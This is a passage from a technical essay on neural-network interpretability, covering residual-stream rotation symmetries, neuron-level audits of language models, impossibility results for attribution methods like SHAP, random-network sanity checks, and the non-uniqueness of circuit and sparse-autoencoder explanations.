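An MLP block computes W_out φ(W_in x) from the normalised stream x. If the stream holds Qx instead, where Q is a rotation, replacing W_in with W_in Qᵀ leaves the preactivations unchanged, because W_in QᵀQx = W_in x. Replacing W_out with QW_out then writes the result in the rotated coordinates. Attention blocks work the same way, since they also read and write through matrices.

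*ARO* (2026) explains that the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, all the layers and the final output matrix must use the same rotation Q, because blocks add their outputs to one shared stream. Some models multiply each coordinate by a learned scale after RMSNorm. These scales would interfere with rotation, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next input matrix can absorb them. Other models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the rest. Ashkboos and colleagues first convert such models to an equivalent form with RMSNorm.

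Even the number of coordinates is partly a matter of choice. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses rectangular matrices in place of Q to widen a model's residual stream without changing the function it computes.

Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream onto its principal components, as descrambling does with hidden signals before turning them into waves. They then delete the weakest components, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. In LLAMA-2 70B, this removed up to 25% of the parameters while keeping 99% of the model's performance on tasks for which it had seen no examples. The network allows this change of coordinates here because the rotated model, before any deletion, computes the same outputs as the original.

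A claim about the fifth coordinate of the residual stream, for example, is therefore not a claim about the function, since another model can compute the same function with different values there. A claim about a direction is safer, because the direction rotates along with the stream. Training may still favour some coordinates, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. The activations of the MLP neurons are the same whatever Q is.

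### Comparing neurons with random directions

The symmetries distinguish neuron axes from other directions in the network, but they don't make neurons interpretable. Researchers can test whether a neuron's axis is easier for people to interpret than other directions by rotating a layer at random and counting how many interpretable units remain.

Early studies disagreed about whether single neurons are more interpretable than combinations of neurons. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues measured how well each unit matched a single concept from a fixed list. As they rotated the fifth layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, further towards a random orientation, fewer units matched a concept.

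Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment in a way that tests the role of φ. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, an image classifier with a ReLU at the end of each residual block, with a version they trained without that ReLU. They also tested ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at that point. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary network but not in the modified one, and increased it in ConvNeXt.

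This is good evidence that the activation function aligns readable concepts with neurons. However, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any coordinates, so a rotation had fewer to remove. The count also depends on the list of concepts, and it excludes units that respond consistently to something not on the list.

*autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports a similar test of principal components, the coordinates behind descrambling, in language models. In that test, about the first 30 of 2,048 components were highly interpretable, while the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. Reading descrambling's output one position at a time would work worse, since each position blends many components.

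### Neurons in current language models

Arora and colleagues compared two sets of coordinates within the same MLP, the activations and the outputs. The activations are the values immediately after φ, one per neuron. The next matrix mixes these values to produce the MLP outputs, which are in the coordinates of the residual stream. Earlier work on circuits had mostly used the outputs to compare neurons with sparse autoencoders.

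Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". For each of four types of sentence, they used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributed to the choice. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, fixed all the others at their average values, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of activations needed about a hundredth as many units as circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better way of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. Sparse autoencoders needed about the same number of units.

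The symmetry argument predicts the hundredfold difference, because φ acts on each activation separately but not on each coordinate of the output. The difference shows that neurons are efficient units for describing a computation, though not necessarily meaningful ones.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied what the neurons mean. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed relevant. The 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, turning the group up or down changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron from the capital group switched the answer from the capital to the state.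 But they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The strongest claim about meaning comes from the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the essay calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI did much the same kind of audit in 2023 and found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

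Cammarata argues that many neurons researchers misread as arbitrary mixtures had grown from one function into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

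Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. An auditor who already expects neurons to grow by association will tend to find a link between two uses, so predicting new activations is a more demanding test.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, ran such tests on the larger but sparser model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, with random directions as baselines. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them to simulate each neuron's activations token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated values, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents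 could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard with a wrong description.

These results apply mainly to strong activations. The simulation figure covers the range where a neuron fires strongly, and Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken. They argue that this imprecision matters little because the model depends less on weak activations.

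Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons by their outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that most kept roughly the same meaning. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though these neurons generally represented related concepts.

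To read a neuron's output vector, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages a model's response to small changes over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt this average, so the lens can give a wrong reading of a vector. Shone and Dunlap got more direct evidence by using the neurons. Selected neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods do. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

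Even if neurons are this tidy, a model has to store far more facts than it has separate coordinates for. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that superposition, which stores extra features in directions that are almost at right angles, happens in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs this compression much more than MLP neurons do, and that using it everywhere would cause too much interference. This remains a conjecture, but it would fit the symmetries, since the residual stream has no preferred axes.

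### How many neurons a model needs

Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss, its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The 92.2% covers only these chosen experts, where the test kept 320 of 4,096 neurons, and excludes a shared expert that processes every token.

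inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
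|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, counting the shared expert raises the share kept from about 8% to about 18%, but ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12%.

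Some of the apparent tidiness may also come from the way a mixture of experts sorts its tokens. Each expert receives only the tokens the model sends to it, which makes its neurons look selective. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

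These counts limit how short an explanation of a whole prediction can be, but they don't show whether each neuron has a single function. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token, and each could still have a clear description. The counts are also compatible with the circuits of about 200 neurons. Those circuits cover one narrow choice, subject-verb agreement, while keeping the overall loss low means preserving everything the model does with a token. So the Goodfire results support reading neurons one at a time, and the reply shows that reading them all gets harder as models grow.

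Because of these symmetries, a test that ranks neurons by raw activation can give different counts for two models that compute the same function. In the gated MLPs of many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which is linear in the input. Doubling the weights of the linear factor and halving the neuron's output vector doubles the activation but leaves the function unchanged. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector before ranking would prevent this rescaling from affecting the result. The contribution scores that Arora and colleagues used are also unaffected, because they multiply a neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in it, and the two scales cancel.

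Even if neurons are good units, there may be better ones. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, requires a basic unit to account accurately for the model's internal activity and to stay clear when the text changes. Neither neurons nor the features that researchers usually learn from activations fully meet these requirements, and the units that the paper's own method finds in Gemma and Llama models do better. Learned units can describe a model well, but φ doesn't single them out as it does neurons, and finding them requires training a second model.

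## Different networks with the same explanation

Two networks with different outputs can have the same descrambled matrix, so a reader can't tell from the matrix alone which network it came from. Feature attributions, which score each input feature, can fail in the same way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can fail completely.

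### Attributions that add up

These attribution methods compare an input with a baseline, which can be a single reference input, such as a black image, or a collection of typical inputs. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model.

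Two of the most common methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, are complete and linear. SHAP switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the change in output that each feature causes along the way.

With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, which must equal the difference between the output and the baseline output. Suppose a lender's model calculates a score from an applicant's income t, with t = 1 for the applicant and t = 0 for the baseline.

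| Score | At t = 0 | At t = 1 | Attribution | Slope at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g(t) = 4t up to t = ½, then 3 − 2t | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| h(t) = 3 − 2t | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| k(t) = 4t − 4t² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The attributions for f and g are equal, but a small rise in income would raise the applicant's score under f and lower it under g. The functions g and h are identical for t ≥ ½, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution for k is zero even though k is the most sensitive of the four to a change in income. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's result because their Shapley values, which SHAP computes, were close to zero.

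### No better than a coin

Bilodeau and colleagues state the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves one way near the input, for example like f, and the alternative is that it behaves another way, like g. The user sees only the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both are worst-case values over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

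Suppose the user rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time on seeing an attribution of 1. Then the user is right about f 70% of the time and right about g 30% of the time. Any other percentage gives the same total, so

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the model and flips a coin also gets a total of 1.

The theorem extends this to any number of features and to any two kinds of behaviour near the input. The proof fixes the behaviour within some distance of the input and then tilts the function further out, where it affects the attribution only through the baseline. With the right tilt, the attribution can take any value. For a model with many features, the proof adds up one such function per feature, and by linearity they don't interfere with one another. The proof works only if the baseline extends beyond the chosen distance and the class of models is flexible enough to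 include these functions. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for them SHAP and integrated gradients give the right answer.

A worst-case theorem leaves open how often ordinary models cause trouble. For the very simple models at² − t, with a drawn from a standard bell curve, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the attribution at t = 1 has a different sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time. This assumes that the baseline inputs have a mean square between ½ and 1 and a mean of zero. (The proposition doesn't mention the condition on the mean, but its proof uses it.)

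They also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The tasks included predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two related local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. So the failures also occur in trained networks, not only in functions built to cause them.

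### Asking the model directly

Despite the theorem, anyone who can run the model can still answer the lender's question by raising the income and seeing what happens to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query once the user has a specific question.

For example, suppose that a model's output never changes by more than the change in a feature, and a user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, because the feature has to move at least 0.01 for the output to change by 0.01. A query at a random point in the range then has at least a one in five chance of detecting the change, and 11 such queries have a better than 90% chance. If the output never changes, the queries can't falsely detect a change.

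Questions about many features at once take many more evaluations. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 evaluations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Both calculations rely on a known limit to how steep the model is. The proof still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients under such a limit, because its bent functions can stay within the limit too. For instance, none of the four scores in the table is ever steeper than 4.

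Judging by the table, reporting the slope might also solve the problem with less computation. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients always succeed for small enough changes, but in their proof, how small depends on the model. No single distance works for all differentiable models. For example, the functions 0 and 10,000t² both have slope 0 at t = 0, but they differ by 1 at t = 0.01.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence on prior knowledge precise. The paper starts from the set of functions a user considers possible. Learning the model's prediction for one input rules out some of these functions, and an explanation of that prediction may rule out more. It defines the explanation as uninformative if, on any finite random sample of other inputs, the remaining functions can still produce every pattern of predictions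 that was possible before.

If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. If the model may also have wiggles, however tiny, the gradient is uninformative, because a wiggle at the input can give it any value. Gradients become informative when there is a limit on how fast they can change, which the example with 10,000t² lacks. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited.

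A counterfactual explanation gives another input that would have received a different decision. If it is the nearest such input, it is always informative, because every closer input must get the original decision. But practical search programs aren't guaranteed to find the nearest one, and without that guarantee, the counterfactual shows only a complex model's decision for a single input.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently complex function can satisfy each one within a tiny region and do anything elsewhere. The results concern what a user can rule out with certainty, which is a strict standard, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful for debugging. Their results cover tabular data, and they leave language models for later work.

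### Saliency maps from random weights

These theorems compare functions that a mathematician can choose freely. An experiment can make a similar comparison by replacing a trained network with a random one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this for saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as pictures to show which pixels matter for an image classifier.

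One test replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map at each stage. Another shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Neither kind of network has learned the real connection between images and labels, so a map that explains this connection should change.

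Gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network.

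With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the maps' signed correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remains because each pixel's attribution contains the factor "pixel minus baseline", so with a black baseline, black pixels get zero whatever the weights are. A person who sees the bird may credit the network with finding it.

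Later work made it less certain which methods pass the sanity checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results depend on how one randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depend on the data. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because its map for the trained network highlighted the relevant object and its map for a random network was visibly different. When an image has only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random network may both highlight it, so a fair comparison needs data on which the two maps ought to differ.

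### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns are called latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random ones. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

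They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model described the passages on which a latent was active. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and judged from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. In a sample of 16 latents from the trained version, scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

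Latents from a random transformer are easy to describe because the transformer still assigns each token a consistent vector. One latent from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people. Another, from a model with randomised weights, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions. Multiplication by random weights preserves this structure because, if an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of equally few transformed directions.

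Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average description score did not show this difference, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training.

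The overlap isn't universal either. In the smallest Pythia models, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones, which agrees with a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, unlike many words, don't have to be rare.

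In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed the latents' directions at random values in one version, and the patterns that activate the latents in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move only a limited distance from random starting points.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
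|---|---|---|
| Activity reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction that training favours. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model tested typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could move these latents a long way towards meaningful directions.

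Their test on artificial data avoids this difficulty because the right answer is known. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions that produced the data.

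### An untrained control for descrambling

The general lesson is to run the same method on an untrained network of the same design and count only the difference between the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this as a statistical test for all interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. In the paper's demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews. Several principal components of its activations appeared to correlate with whether a review was favourable, because the analysis tested many components without correcting for the number of tests.

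For descrambling, one would give an untrained network the same inputs, find its best P with the same score, and compare the two descrambled matrices. A concentration of the weights in a few directions could count as a finding, but smooth output waves would not, since a random matrix produces them too. The comparison should use a number chosen in advance, because pictures easily mislead, as the bird's outline shows. It should also use several untrained networks. If training had no effect on the number, a trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than every one of 19 untrained networks. The 100 DEERNets that Amey and colleagues compared can't serve this purpose, because they were all trained.

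A difference from random weights shows that training mattered, but not which part of training. A second control, based on the shuffled-label test of Adebayo and colleagues, is to train DEERNet on the same signals with the distance distributions shuffled among them. Any pattern that still appears probably comes from the signals and not from the task of converting them into distances.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating a network's internal signals at random. Descrambling would give the same result after the rotation, because any rotation cancels in TUᵀS, just as a swap of two hidden units does. A descrambled layer therefore can't support any claim about individual hidden units, however much it differs from an untrained one.

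The paper calls passing such controls "a low bar". The controls can reveal that a method finds the same thing in every network, but several explanations of a single trained network may still pass them.

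## One network with several valid explanations

The problem of rival explanations that fit equally well is older than neural networks. Psychologists encountered it in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains people's scores on many tests with a few hidden factors, such as verbal or numerical ability.

### Rotated factors

Leaving out noise, factor analysis assumes that

x = Az,

where x holds the test scores, measured from their averages, and z holds independent factors with a mean square of 1 each. The entries of A, called loadings, give the effect of each factor on each test. For any rotation Q, the same scores also equal (AQᵀ)(Qz), which makes Qz the factors and AQᵀ the loadings.

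Suppose an arithmetic test has the loadings (5, 0) and a vocabulary test has (0, 5), so that each test measures a single ability. If Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the loadings become (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and each test depends on both factors. Under either account, both scores have a mean square of 25 and are uncorrelated. If the factors are normally distributed, the two accounts predict the same data, so testing more people can't show which is correct.

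Analysts therefore add a criterion, often varimax, which favours factors with a few large loadings and many small ones. Descrambling uses the smoothness score in the same way, to select coordinates according to what the analyst wants the result to look like, but the score does not fully determine them.

Independent signals with bell-curve distributions stay independent after a rotation, but most other independent signals don't. For example, if two independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, their pairs of values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to recover independent signals from a linear mixture, up to their order and scale.

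### Factors that no method can separate

Clues of this kind are not enough if the mixture may be nonlinear, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied methods that look for the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as the shape and position of an object in an image. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in it.

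Their theorem states that for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which, almost everywhere, each new factor depends on all of the old ones. One can build such a set by stretching each factor so that it follows a bell curve, rotating the stretched factors, and reversing the stretching. For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, using the rotation above leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged but turns (0.9, 0.5) into about (0.78, 0.85). Changing only the first factor therefore changes both new ones, even though the new factors are independent and evenly spread, like the old ones.

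A method receives only the data, and both sets of factors can produce the same data with the same frequencies. A representation that separates the factors in one set mixes those in the other.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. Seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers could not identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

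The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours the right answer. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point and says a method could add explicit labels, implicit supervision, or a built-in preference for certain solutions. One such preference is sparsity, meaning that the observed quantities depend on as few factors as possible. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves that, under some further conditions, sparsity restores a generalised form of uniqueness even for nonlinear mixtures.

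Anyone looking for separate concepts in a hidden layer is in a similar position, with the activations as the data. The network's weights and activation function give some extra information, but it may not be enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

Méloux and colleagues tested this on their XOR network, which is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate by choosing a boundary, counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and checking that the gates fit together.

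An even smaller example shows how several interpretations can fit the same network. Suppose two hidden units respond to a pair of binary inputs as follows. The rest of the network returns 1 if the units' values sum to between 2 and 4, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

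Unit 1 is an OR gate with a boundary at 0.5, a copy of the first input at 1.5, and an AND gate at 2.5. Unit 2 has the same options, except that with the middle boundary it copies the second input. Three of the nine combinations contain enough information to work out XOR: OR with AND, AND with OR, and the two copies. A reader can therefore describe the layer either as passing on its inputs or as having already computed OR and AND.

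Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfectly accurate circuits in their own network. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for the units that hold its intermediate values. The test for this is an interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some activations with those from a second input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

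In the example, when the input is (0, 1), we can replace unit 2's value with its value for (1, 0). The units then hold 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the output is 1. If the units are copies of the inputs, both inputs now count as 0, and this interpretation wrongly predicts an output of 0. If the units are OR and AND, their values are 1 and 0, and "OR but not AND" correctly predicts 1. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, however, the copy interpretation predicts 14 outputs correctly and "OR but not AND" only 11. The intervention can therefore distinguish between interpretations that make the same predictions on every ordinary input, and it shows that neither of these two is a perfect account.

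It narrowed down the explanations much less in the trained network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with a perfect score, after leaving out redundant mappings. These included mappings for both algorithms.

They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five units. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 at width two to 910,000 at width five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The counts of circuits and interpretations are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest circuits and any gate spread over several units.

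Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations. The number dropped significantly up to four gates and showed no clear change after that. This suggests that part of the ambiguity arises because the task is simple. XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit can match all of them in many ways.

A larger test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues could not search the whole network, so they searched only the last few layers, which have three units each, using activations from real images as input. They found 3,209 valid circuits in these layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209.

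They acknowledge that these are toy models and that the problem may not arise in large language models. They add that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The intermediate values of an algorithm need not sit in separate units, so researchers often transform the activations, make the replacement in the new coordinates, and transform back. The reversible function they use, called an alignment map, is usually a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

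In the two-unit example, the copies interpretation failed only when a replacement left the units at (1, 1) or (2, 2), which no ordinary input produces. A flexible alignment map can keep the four ordinary states unchanged and, when mapping back to the units, turn (1, 1) into (0.1, 0.1) and (2, 2) into (2.9, 2.9). The network returns 0 for both, as the interpretation predicts, so the interpretation passes all 16 tests. "OR but not AND" also fails only in states that no ordinary input produces, so another map can give it a perfect score. The network is unchanged in both cases, so the improvement comes from the maps.

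Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map of this kind exists for any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps
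- the network already solves the task.

Under the last assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, however it reaches them.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues also dropped this assumption. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm they tested checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible map, it matched Pythia language models perfectly even when their weights were random. It also matched the two smallest trained models to some extent, though they had never learned the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, flexible maps scored above 80% on random networks, where guessing would give 50%.

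These random networks are the same kind of control as in the last section, and the flexible maps fail it, evidently because they learned the task themselves. Rotations did better, since they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained Pythia model. But they assume that the network stores information along straight directions, which may not be true of every concept. They also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too can add something the model lacks.

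One safeguard is to test a map on data that wasn't used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked well. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it will generalise or that anyone can learn it from limited data.

### When sparsity gives a unique answer

Sparse autoencoders add a different assumption, that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Rotation can change sparsity, so this assumption can single out particular directions.

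*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for a description to be unique. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions that use at most m directions each. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that cancels, which the spark rules out. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, so no activation has two different one-direction descriptions. If two directions are allowed, (3, 4) can be described as either 5 times the third direction or 3 times the first plus 4 times the second.

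This condition applies once the dictionary is known. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a result about the dictionary itself. It assumes that a true dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K directions for each input, that the inputs cover the combinations of directions thoroughly, and that small sets of directions never come close to cancelling. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that describes every input with K or fewer directions must have more directions in total than the true one. No dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K directions, and a dictionary with fewer directions in total than the true one needs at least 2K of them for some input.

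They compare this to a language with a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. The word saves space, but describing a tree on its own then takes a second word to remove the sidewalk.

The theorem does not establish whether real activations have a true dictionary, which remains an open question. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers know little about whether trained autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet conditions like these. It adds that the simple encoder in most autoencoders may be unable to find the sparsest description even with the right dictionary.

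### Autoencoders from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that the dictionary an autoencoder learns depends heavily on its random starting weights. These weights would not matter if a layer had one correct dictionary and training always found it. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, then matched the latents one to one. They counted two matched latents as shared if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

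In a small Pythia model, two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Larger autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents. Older ReLU designs were more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active.

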